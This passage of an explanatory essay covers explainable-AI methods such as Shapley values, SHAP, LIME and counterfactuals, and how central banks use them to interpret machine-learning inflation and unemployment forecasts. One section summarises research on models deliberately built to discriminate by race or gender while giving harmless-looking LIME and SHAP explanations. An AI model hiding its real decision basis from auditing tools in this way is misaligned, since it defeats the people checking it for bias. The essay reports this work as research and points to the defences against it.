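| LIME | How does the model behave close to this case? | A developer looking for odd behaviour |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have had to be different for another result? | A refused loan applicant |
| Permutation importance | Which inputs does the model need to be accurate? | A validator reviewing the whole model |
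| Weights on past episodes | Which earlier periods shaped this forecast? | A policymaker who knows the history |

Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021), in *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*, describe who needs explanations when the ECB uses machine learning models to check its statistics. Data scientists want to catch models that rely on accidental patterns. Economists and statisticians may have to justify individual results, sometimes to auditors. Managers who decide whether to adopt a model care more about how often it will be wrong and the consequences of its errors. The public needs reliable figures and clear notice of changes.

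### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them as a way to divide a payout among players who had contributed different amounts. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes how this applies to machine learning, with each input as a player and the prediction as the payout. The amount to divide is the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction.

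Suppose a model forecasts inflation from wage growth and firms' selling-price expectations, the two inputs that drove the revisions to the ECB forest's forecasts in 2025. Its average forecast is 2.0%. Given only today's wage growth, it forecasts 2.3%. Given only today's expectations, it forecasts 2.2%, and given both, it forecasts 2.9%. An economist wants to divide the rise of 0.9 percentage points between the two inputs.

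Shapley's method adds the inputs one at a time and measures how much each one changes the forecast. Because that change depends on the order in which the inputs are added, the method averages each input's effect over every possible order.

| Order | Wages add | Expectations add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages first | 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3 | 2.9 − 2.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expectations first | 2.9 − 2.2 = 0.7 | 2.2 − 2.0 = 0.2 | 0.9 |
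| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Wage growth alone adds 0.3 points and price expectations alone add 0.2, or 0.5 together. The other 0.4 points come from an interaction, because high wage growth raises the forecast more when firms also expect to charge higher prices. Whichever input is added second is credited with the whole interaction, so averaging the two orders gives each input half of it. Wages get 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 points, and expectations get 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The equal split is a convention about fairness, and a reader who sees only the final figures cannot tell that there was an interaction. A variant called the Shapley-Taylor index reports the interaction separately, here as 0.3 for wages, 0.2 for expectations and 0.4 for the combination.

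For any number of inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs without i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the forecast when only those inputs are known. S ∪ {i} is that set with i added, so the second bracket is the change in the forecast when i becomes known too. An exclamation mark means a factorial; for example, 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1. Σ means adding up the results for every possible S, including the empty set.

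The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always ½, so the value for wages is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.5, as in the table. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 in each of the two cases where exactly one other input comes before it.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, name three properties that an explanation of this additive kind should have:

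- Local accuracy: the contributions and the starting value add up to the forecast. Here 2.0 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.9.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the case gets a contribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input makes at least as much difference as before, whatever else is known, its contribution does not fall.

Building on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, they showed that Shapley values are the only contributions with all three properties. For a linear model with independent inputs, each contribution is the input's coefficient times the input's value minus its average. If a rent formula adds 10 euros per square metre and the average flat has 60 square metres, size contributes 100 euros to the predicted rent of a flat with 70.

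### What it means to remove an input

The proof of uniqueness takes v(S) as given, but an economist still has to choose how to calculate a forecast when some inputs are missing, because most models cannot run without all their inputs. The economist could train a separate model for every set of inputs, but this is slow and explains those models instead of the one in use.

The usual solution is to fill the gap with values from a reference data set. To find the forecast from wages alone, the economist keeps today's wage growth and inserts selling-price expectations from a past month. She repeats this for many other months and averages the forecasts, which gives 2.3% in the example. Replacing both inputs with past values gives the starting point of 2.0%.

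The contributions therefore always account for the difference between a forecast and the average forecast for the reference data. If all the reference months came from a period of high inflation, that average might be 5%, and the contributions would have to account for today's forecast being 2.1 points lower.

The division also depends on which past months the method averages over. When wages are growing fast, firms usually expect to raise prices, so today's wage growth is some evidence of their expectations. Lundberg and Lee take this into account by defining the forecast from wages alone as the average over cases with similar wages. To simplify the calculation, they then allow the inputs to be treated as independent, which means drawing from all months alike. Suppose averaging over similar cases gave 2.7% for wages alone and 2.4% for expectations alone. Wages would then receive 0.6 points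 and expectations 0.3. Both divisions add up to 0.9 and both are Shapley values, but they measure slightly different things, since only the one based on similar cases accounts for the link between wages and expectations.

### How SHAP copes with sixty inputs

With two inputs there are four sets to evaluate, and each additional input doubles that number. The ECB's forest has 60 economic variables, so there are 2⁶⁰ sets, or more than a billion billion. A computer that evaluated a billion sets per second would need about 36 years to explain one forecast. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), exact calculation is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a fast method that works for every model.

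Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a group of methods for approximating Shapley values. One of these methods, which predates their paper, averages over a random sample of input orders. Four hundred orders of 60 inputs require about 24,000 forecasts, which is manageable. The averages are not exact, and halving the sampling error takes about four times as many orders.

Their own general method, Kernel SHAP, turns the problem into a regression. It fits a formula that adds a fixed contribution for each input included. In the inflation example, the formula must give 2.0% with neither input and 2.9% with both, so the contributions must add up to 0.9 points. It must also come as close as possible to 2.3% for wages alone and 2.2% for expectations alone. The best fit gives wages 0.5 points and expectations 0.4, the same as before, although its results for each input alone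 are 0.2 points too high.

With more inputs, Kernel SHAP gives most weight to sets that contain almost none or almost all of them. Lundberg and Lee derived the exact weights that make the regression produce Shapley values. A sample of sets is enough to approximate these values, and it takes fewer forecasts than sampling orders of the inputs to reach similar accuracy. A later method, Tree SHAP, is faster for forests because it uses the structure of the trees.

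### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in 2016, a year before SHAP. It starts from one case, makes many variations on it and runs the black box on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one, and gives more weight to variations that are closer to the original. In the notation of Lundberg and Lee, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

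L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where f is the black box, π is the weight given to nearby cases, L measures how far g is from f on the weighted cases, and Ω is a penalty for making g complicated.

For a text, the variations leave out some of the words, while for an image they replace patches with the average of the surrounding pixels. A developer whose model sorts social media posts by whether the writer expects inflation or deflation could use LIME to find out which words determined how a particular post was classified. If one of them were a user's name, the developer would know that something was wrong.

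The inflation example shows how LIME differs from Shapley values. If LIME gives a weight of 1 to the actual case, ½ to each case with one input missing, and ¼ to the case with neither, and uses no penalty, the best linear formula starts at 1.82% and adds 0.57 percentage points for wages and 0.47 for expectations. The total is 2.86%, slightly below the actual forecast of 2.9%. Both contributions are larger than the Shapley values because LIME gives more weight to cases near the actual one, where each input adds more to the forecast because the other is present.

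Lundberg and Lee object that LIME chooses its weights by rule of thumb, so the contributions it assigns to the inputs need not add up to the forecast. This matters if the economist has to explain the full 0.9 points in a briefing, but much less if a developer only wants to know which words a model relied on.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the inputs that would have led to a different result, but not how much each input contributed. Suppose a lender's model rejects a woman who earns 2,400 euros a month and has 6,000 euros of credit-card debt. A program tries out changes and finds that the model would have accepted her with 4,500 euros of debt or a monthly income of 2,900 euros.

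To compare the changes on a common scale, the program could divide each one by how much that input typically varies among applicants, say 3,000 euros for debt and 800 euros for monthly income. The change in debt is then 1,500/3,000 = 0.5, and the change in income is 500/800 = 0.63. The change in debt is smaller, so the lender would tell her that it would have approved the loan if her debt had been 4,500 euros. In general, the program searches among the inputs for which the model gives the result the applicant wanted, and picks the inputs x′ that are closest to the actual inputs x.

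The change a counterfactual proposes also has to be possible. An applicant cannot become ten years younger, for example. Mougan and colleagues therefore refer to the minimal feasible change, and point to software that lets the user set how hard each input is to change. Their intended user is an expert working with the ECB's data rather than a borrower. When a model classifies an entry in that data, a counterfactual can show the expert what correction would change the classification.

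Rate-setters could use counterfactuals too. A statement such as "the forecast would have been below 2.5% if wage growth had been 3.2% instead of 4%" resembles the answer MPs wanted when they asked Andrew Bailey what he would need to see to vote for another cut. But the statement would describe only the model's forecast, and the governor would still have to say how he would respond to that forecast.

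### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input. An analyst takes past forecasts whose outcomes are known and shuffles the values of one input, so that March might receive another month's wage growth. If the average error rises from 0.3 to 0.5 points, the importance of wages is 0.2. The analyst then restores the wage figures and shuffles the next input.

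This gives a simple ranking for the whole model, but it cannot explain today's forecast because nobody knows the outcome yet. Averaging many explanations of single cases also gives an overall picture. Jung and Bracke, writing on a blog for Bank of England staff, did this with a model that predicts defaults from data on 6 million UK mortgages. The age of the mortgage was the most important driver in both the learned model and a simpler one. The two models mostly relied on the same inputs, although the interest rate was an exception.

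Jung and Bracke found it hardest to explain what the learned model would do under new conditions, for example if interest rates rose to 10%. Unlike a straight line, a learned model may have no clear extension beyond the data, so someone has to test it directly under the new conditions.

### Unemployment forecasts at the Bank of England

*An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting* (Buckmann and Joseph, 2022), a Bank of England working paper, combines several of these methods. It proposes three steps: compare the learned models with simpler ones, measure what each input contributes, and test whether those contributions are statistically reliable.

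They tried this on US data from 1959 to 2019, forecasting the change in the unemployment rate a year ahead. The inputs were the latest change in unemployment and nine other series, such as industrial production, share prices and consumption. They made 359 test forecasts, for January 1990 to November 2019, and used only earlier data to train the models each time.

Gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, had an average error of 0.56 percentage points. Ridge regression, a linear method that keeps coefficients small, had an error of 0.64. Most of the advantage came after the financial crisis of September 2008, when gradient boosting had an error of 0.72 and ridge regression 0.89. But a formula that used only past unemployment had an error of just 0.61 over the whole period, and the difference between it and gradient boosting narrowly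 missed statistical significance at the usual threshold.

For the second step, Buckmann and Joseph calculated Shapley values for each forecast and plotted them against the inputs. The curves were similar for all four types of learned model. Large falls in share prices raised the unemployment forecast a lot, while large gains lowered it only a little. A moderate recent rise in unemployment made a further increase more likely, but a very large one made it less likely, because many of the largest rises came in recessions that were followed by recoveries. Ridge regression can fit only straight lines, so it missed both patterns. The agreement among the learned models makes it less likely that the curves are a quirk of one algorithm, though all four could have fitted the same chance pattern in the data.

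The researchers also compared the Shapley values with permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling an input's values increases the forecast errors. The two methods ranked the inputs differently. In the random forest, for example, the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills was more important by permutation than by Shapley values. An input can change the forecasts a lot without making them more accurate, particularly when its relationship with unemployment has changed since the training period. When the researchers measured how much shuffling changed the forecasts instead of the errors, the results were closer to the Shapley values.

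The third step, which they call a Shapley regression, checks the contributions against what happened. It fits the equation

yₜ = β₀ + β₁φ₁ₜ + β₂φ₂ₜ + … + εₜ,

where yₜ is the actual change in unemployment, φ₁ₜ is the contribution of the first input to the forecast for month t, and εₜ is the remaining error. A coefficient β of 1 means that actual unemployment moved in line with the input's contribution. A coefficient above 1 means that the model understated the input's effect, and one between 0 and 1 that it overstated it. If the test cannot rule out that β is zero or negative, there is no good evidence that the input helped.

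| Input | Boosting: coefficient | Boosting: share of contributions | Ridge: coefficient | Ridge: share of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1.13 | 22% | 2.28 | 19% |
| Share prices | 0.94 | 19% | 0.91 | 32% |
| Consumption | 1.10 | 18% | 0.97 | 17% |
| Recent change in unemployment | 1.44 | 18% | 9.79 | 3% |

All these inputs passed the test in both models. The coefficient of 9.79 shows that ridge regression gave recent unemployment far too little weight, as expected if the true relationship is curved, since ridge regression fits a straight line. Unlike a chart of Shapley values, the test uses the actual outcomes. But it shows only that an input's contributions moved together with unemployment, and a third factor could have caused both.

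Buckmann and Joseph think that the calculation of Shapley values is hard to explain to people without technical training, but that the idea of a contribution to a forecast is easy to understand. They recommend showing decision-makers a chart of the best model's contributions and leaving comparisons between models to analysts. They also found that a small set of inputs chosen by experts gave the best balance between accuracy and clarity.

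### What drove the risk of high Czech inflation

The Czech National Bank has applied Shapley values to the risk of high inflation as well as to the most likely outcome. In *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation*, Blaha, Botka and colleagues (2026) built a quantile forest like the ECB's, using 72 monthly indicators from May 2002 to September 2025. One of the four is Aleš Michl, the bank's governor, so at least one rate-setter knows this model well.

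An ordinary quantile forest uses the median of its range as its single forecast. The Czech version takes a weighted average of five points in the range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and adjusts the weights according to how accurate each point was over the past year. In tests from 2011 onwards, its typical error for headline inflation six months ahead was 0.66, compared with 0.71 for the forest's median and 0.74 for a formula based on past inflation. At twelve months, a group of linear models did just as well.

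To explain a forecast, Blaha and colleagues sampled 400 orders of the inputs and replaced missing inputs with values from 2005 to 2019, a period of fairly stable inflation. They took all the replacements from the same month, so these were at least consistent with one another. They also started from zero instead of the average forecast, so the contributions add up to the whole forecast. Because many of the 72 indicators move together, the researchers reported total contributions for broad groups, such as inflation expectations, producer prices and real activity (spending, production and employment), rather than for each indicator.

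They were most interested in the 95th percentile, which inflation should exceed only one time in twenty. From 2012 to 2017, real activity contributed most to it. Foreign influences became more important before the pandemic, and expectations dominated when inflation was at its highest. Expectations have mattered less since 2023, but still more than before 2022. The 5th percentile, which represents the risk of low inflation, depended mainly on producer prices and real activity. During the surge of 2022 and 2023, however, the forest briefly gave more weight to the persistence of inflation itself.

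Data on energy and other commodities contributed surprisingly little to the forecast at the peak, but when the researchers forecast each part of the consumer price index separately, fuel was at times the largest source of upside risk. Both results can be right, because the separate forecasts show which prices might rise, while the Shapley values show which data the forecast relied on. Blaha and colleagues suggest that measures of expectations already reflected the news about energy.

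The researchers argue that a central bank has less need to keep policy tight if the upside risk comes from fuel, since it has little influence over world energy prices. It would have more reason to act if people no longer expected inflation to return to the target. The Shapley values cannot show which of these was happening, and the researchers call them descriptive, not causal.

The forest also underestimated how high inflation would go. Actual inflation rose above the 95th percentile during the surge, and it peaked at 18%, according to a speech by the governor of the Czech National Bank. Explaining the forecasts from that time would have meant explaining forecasts that were far too low.

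### Tracing a forecast to past episodes

Dividing a forecast among inputs becomes less useful when there are hundreds of them. In *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2025) propose dividing it among past periods instead. Their 245 US economic series became 1,732 inputs after they added earlier values and moving averages. But the training data covered only 235 quarters, from 1961 to 2019, and economists already know a good deal about many of them.

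Quantile forests like the ECB's already forecast this way. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues showed that one can rewrite the forecasts of many other models in the same form:

forecast = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N y_N,

where yᵢ is the outcome in past quarter i and wᵢ is its weight. The product wᵢyᵢ is that quarter's contribution.

For ridge regression, the weights are

w = xX′(XX′ + λI)⁻¹.

Here x holds today's inputs, X holds the inputs for all past quarters, one quarter per row, and X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The number λ sets how strongly the method shrinks its coefficients, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The product xX′ measures how similar today's inputs are to those of each past quarter. The rest of the formula corrects for similarities among the past quarters, so that ten nearly identical ones do not count as ten separate precedents.

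Suppose a model has only one past quarter to learn from and applies no shrinkage. In that quarter, wage growth was 1 point above average and price expectations were 2 points above. If today's figures are the same, the quarter's weight is (1 × 1 + 2 × 2)/(1² + 2²) = 1. If wage growth is now 1 point below average and expectations are 2 points below, the weight is −1, and the model reverses the sign of that quarter's outcome. If wage growth is 2 points above average and expectations are 1 point below, the weight is (2 × 1 − 1 × 2)/5 = 0.

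A neural network can usually be treated this way too, because its last layer is typically a linear formula applied to the previous layer's outputs. The researchers ran a ridge regression on those outputs, which took less than two seconds and reproduced the network's forecasts with more than 99% accuracy. One can also calculate Shapley values for past quarters, but that requires retraining the model on many subsets of the data, some of them very small.

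They applied the method to US inflation after the pandemic. Inflation was 4.5% in the third quarter of 2020, but every model's forecast was too low, and some were around −5%. The weights showed that the forecasts were low because the models relied heavily on the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. One neural network gave more than 20% of its weight to the first quarter of 2009 alone. Some models also treated 2020 as the opposite of the late 1970s, which pushed their forecasts further down. An economist who saw these weights could have questioned the comparisons before the official figure came out.

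*Explaining machine learning based forecasts through historical analogies* compares two models whose forecasts differed in early 2021 on whether high inflation was coming. A neural network with a structure based on economic theory gave weight to the late 1970s, especially the second quarter of 1979, when an oil crisis was beginning. Gradient boosting relied instead on the low and stable inflation of the previous 30 years. By the second quarter of 2022, when inflation peaked, both models gave high weight to the 1970s.

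A historical comparison is much easier to discuss in a meeting than 1,732 contributions, because policymakers often argue from such comparisons. But the comparison with the 1970s looks convincing partly because everyone now knows what happened next. In slides from March 2026, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compare the models' errors with those of a simple formula based on past inflation. From 2021 to early 2024, the theory-based network's errors were 10% smaller than the formula's, and those of gradient boosting were about the same. When the test also included 2020, the network's errors were 36% larger than the formula's and those of gradient boosting were 20% smaller.

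Forecasts of economic growth give another reason for caution. In 2022 several of the models wrongly predicted a significant contraction because they put a lot of weight on earlier periods when the Federal Reserve had raised rates quickly. An economist could have seen from the weights exactly which precedents the forecasts depended on, but not whether 2022 would turn out like them.

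## How far can these explanations be trusted?

In the inflation example, the explanation attributed 0.5 percentage points of the forecast to wages and 0.4 to firms' selling-price expectations. The economist calculated these figures by replacing a missing input with values from every past month. She could instead have used only months when the known input was close to its current value, and with some historical data this would rank selling-price expectations above wages.

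Suppose that wages grew as fast as they do now in a third of past months. Firms expected price rises as large as today's in only one month in twenty, and in four out of five of those months wages were growing fast too. The model forecasts 2.9% when both inputs are high and 1.85% when only expectations are. If the economist averages over all months, the forecast from expectations alone is

1/3 × 2.9 + 2/3 × 1.85 = 2.2%.

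If she averages only over months with similar expectations, it is

4/5 × 2.9 + 1/5 × 1.85 ≈ 2.7%.

High expectations are a strong sign of fast wage growth, but expectations were this high in only about one in eight of the months when wages were growing fast. The forecast from wages alone therefore stays at about 2.3%.

| Order | Wages add | Expectations add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages first | 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3 | 2.9 − 2.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 |
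| Expectations first | 2.9 − 2.7 = 0.2 | 2.7 − 2.0 = 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.9 |

Expectations now matter more than twice as much as wages, although the model and its forecast have not changed. (With the figures in the earlier illustration, the same rule widened the lead of wages. The result depends on how the two inputs moved together in the past.)

The two answers measure different things, so neither is simply wrong. Averaging over all months shows how the model's output responds to one input while the other varies freely, which is useful to a developer checking the model. Averaging over similar months shows how much a person who learns only one input should revise her guess about the forecast, taking into account what that input implies about the missing one.

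Each rule also has a weakness. Averaging over all months makes the model forecast from combinations that hardly ever occurred, such as very high expectations with slow wage growth, for which its output may be meaningless. Averaging over similar months can credit an input that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses only wages, but expectations have always moved exactly in step with them. Either input alone is enough to predict the 2.9% forecast, so each receives 0.45 points, even though changing the expectations figure would not change the forecast. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite two earlier papers that found this problem. An economist who shows rate-setters a chart of contributions should therefore tell them which rule she used.

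### When methods disagree about the same case

The choice of explanation method makes a larger difference. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy had made refusal more likely according to one method and less likely according to another.

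The researchers turned the interviewees' complaints into measures. Suppose one method ranks wages, expectations and oil as the top three inputs, and another ranks wages, oil and the exchange rate. The lists share two of their three inputs, so their "feature agreement" is 2/3. Only wages has the same position in both, so their "rank agreement" is 1/3. Other measures compare the direction of an input's effect, or the order of a whole list.

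Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four data sets. One described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven inputs each, and another described 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty. For a neural network that rated the defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applicants, perhaps because there were more inputs to rank. It was stronger still for a network that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the importance of patches very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the other four methods, which score single pixels, gave very different rankings from one another, with a rank correlation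 of 0.001 for one pair.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Four of the six use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Shapley values measure how far an input has moved the output from its average. In the earlier rent formula, each square metre adds 10 euros, so a gradient method would correctly rate size as important even for a flat with exactly the average floor area. SHAP would correctly rate size as unimportant for that flat, because it contributes nothing to the difference from the average rent.

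However, the data scientists did not generally choose between methods on these grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They favoured Kernel SHAP most, choosing it in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how new it was, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two proposed to measure which explanation was more faithful to the model.

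Intuition is a poor test of an explanation because explanations are most valuable when they reveal something unexpected. Dean Pomerleau might well have preferred an explanation that his network steered by the road to one that it steered by the grass, even though the grass was the right answer. There is also no generally accepted measure of an explanation's correctness, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list among the main limitations of these methods. They also warn that a small change in the inputs can produce a drastically different explanation. Mougan and colleagues add that retraining a model on new data can change the explanation of an old decision, so an auditor who checks the same decision before and after retraining may get contradictory answers.

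*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree. This could spare users some confusion. But it changes the model rather than the explanations, so it does not help anyone who has to explain a model already in use. Two methods can also agree and both be misleading.

### Models built to hide their bias

The disagreements above were unintentional, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone could also deceive the methods on purpose. They built models that decided real cases purely by race or gender, using data on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. Standard versions of LIME and SHAP gave harmless-looking explanations for these models. Both methods test a model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike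 any real person, so the model's output for those cases can differ from its output for real applicants.

An explanation that leaves out race is weak evidence of fairness when it comes from a lender with something to hide. But a regulator could detect a model that decides purely by race by comparing real decisions across groups, because everyone in one group would get the favourable result and nobody in the other would. This test needs no explanation method, although its results would be harder to interpret if the bias were subtler. Deception is also less of a concern when central bank economists explain their own forecasting model, because they have little reason to deceive themselves.

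Researchers have since worked on defences against such attacks, including *SHLIME* (2025). A successful defence would make deliberate deception harder, but would not settle which of several honest explanations to believe.

### A limit on what contributions can reveal

People often use Shapley values to predict what would happen if an input changed. A loan applicant whose income has a positive contribution may assume that a higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this inference can be no better than a guess.

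The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Completeness, also called local accuracy, means that the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

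The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around today's value and that some of the reference data lie outside the range the user is asking about. Finally, it assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way near today's value and another way further off. Neural networks of reasonable size are this flexible, but linear models are not.

A model with a single input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the reference data consist of three months, with wage growth of 1, 2 and 3%, and wage growth is now 4%. Two models give these inflation forecasts:

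| Wage growth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 4% (today) | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 4.5% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

The average forecast for the reference months is 2.0% in both models, so wages contribute 0.9 points in both. But if wage growth rose to 4.5%, the forecast would go up in model A and down in model B. Someone who sees only the contribution of 0.9 points cannot tell which model produced it. Bends like the one in model B occur, for example, in the effect of recent unemployment on the Bank of England's unemployment forecasts.

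The theorem says that for any two such behaviours and any rule for telling them apart from the contributions alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule reports a fall when the forecast falls, and specificity is the chance that it reports no fall when there is none. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and no rule can make them add up to more than 1.

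The theorem covers the worst case, so SHAP might do better on the models people train in practice. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets. Five were tables, one of them on credit approval, and three were collections of images. They tested whether SHAP and other methods could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. They found the true answers by changing the input and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

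People use Shapley values to predict the effect of a change, although the values were designed only to divide up a forecast. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that particular entry rules had no effect on the trials' measure of patient survival.

Their own remedy is to ask the model directly. To find out whether an input matters, the user tries n random values within a distance δ of the present one, and checks whether the output ever changes by more than ε. If the output cannot change faster than L per unit of input, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

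1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, the bracket is 0.6, so five runs detect the effect with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs have to change together. With ten inputs, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 runs.

Rate-setters can answer many of their questions by running the model once. An economist who wants to know what it would forecast if wage growth were 4.5% can enter 4.5% and read the forecast. She doesn't need Shapley values for this, and they could mislead her.

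### What imperfect explanations can still catch

Some critics, such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, want people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use transparent models instead. Defenders of explanation methods reply that even a rough explanation can expose a gross error. Mougan and colleagues write that data scientists at the ECB can use SHAP and LIME as sanity checks for accidental correlations and for "data leakage", in which an input contains information that would not be available when the model is used. For example, if an explanation attributed nearly all of an inflation model's forecast to one of its 60 inputs, the economists would want to know whether the statistics office had later revised that series to match actual inflation.

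Staff of the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, made a similar but cautious case in the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019). They thought explanations could help show whether a model makes economic sense or relies on statistical quirks, but warned that the explanations might be only indicative, and not enough where somebody needs a nearly complete account.

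These accounts describe how people use the methods, or might use them, but don't test whether the methods work. The chest X-ray study by DeGrave and colleagues is better evidence. Its saliency maps pointed to a serious fault, the network's reliance on letters printed on the images, but it took an experiment on the model to prove it.

This is compatible with the poor results for images in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests because the tasks were different. Those tests concerned single pixels in single images. DeGrave and colleagues were looking for a large fault that recurred across many images, and they could recognise a printed letter as something a doctor would ignore. A rough method can reveal a fault like that even if it is unreliable about details.

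A suspicious explanation gives a developer good reason to test the model, but a reassuring one proves little, since Slack and colleagues were able to build biased models with reassuring explanations.

### Why a driver of the forecast need not cause inflation

Even a faithful explanation describes the model, not the economy. Suppose oil has become more expensive, and firms expect to raise their prices because their energy bills have gone up. If the model has no data on oil, the explanation might attribute to firms' price expectations 0.65 of the 0.9 points by which the inflation forecast exceeds its average. A rate-setter who reads this might conclude that expectations are pushing up inflation, and that a stern speech could remove most of the problem. A speech that persuaded firms to give lower figures in the next survey would lower the forecast but not their energy bills.

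Wages could also mislead the rate-setter. Even if they do cause inflation, the central bank may find them hard to influence quickly, for example if most of this year's pay deals are already signed. Before acting on an input's contribution, the rate-setter needs to know whether the input affects inflation and whether policy affects the input, and Shapley values don't measure either.

The error can even reverse the apparent effect of the policy rate. Suppose a central bank raises its rate only when staff see inflation heading for 4%, and each rise brings inflation down to 3%. At other times, it leaves the rate alone and inflation is 2%. A model that receives data on the rate, but not the staff's warnings, learns to forecast, correctly, 3% after a rise and 2% otherwise. If the bank raised its rate in half of the past periods, the average forecast is 2.5% and a rate rise has a Shapley value of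 +0.5 percentage points. A rate-setter who took this as the effect of raising the rate would stop doing so, and inflation would reach 4% the next time staff gave a warning.

This example has only one input, so the result does not depend on how the economist fills in missing inputs. The explanation is also faithful, because the model does raise its forecast when the rate goes up. To learn the effect of a rate rise, economists need cases in which the rate changed for reasons unrelated to the outlook for inflation, or a theory of how the economy responds. Even then, the effect may change once people notice that the bank is behaving differently, a problem known as the Lucas critique.

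A loan applicant only needs to know how the model responds, because changing its output is enough to get her the loan. A rate-setter, by contrast, gains nothing from a lower forecast if inflation stays the same.

### People who see how a model works

Even a correct explanation helps only if people make better decisions with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either eight inputs or only two, floor area and the number of bathrooms. The predictions for ordinary flats were the same in every version, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers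 presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised estimating the prices of ten flats, with the true prices shown afterwards, and then estimated twelve more. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. This made their estimates less accurate, because on ordinary flats the model was more accurate on average than people who adjusted its predictions.

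The last two flats were unusual. One was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who saw a black box, even though the cause was on the screen. Accepting a model's advice when it is wrong is called over-reliance. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

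The explanation must have been faithful, because it was the model itself. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients corrected it better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. A central bank could easily copy both remedies. Staff could write down their own forecast first, and the software could warn them when today's data are unlike the past.

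### The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment

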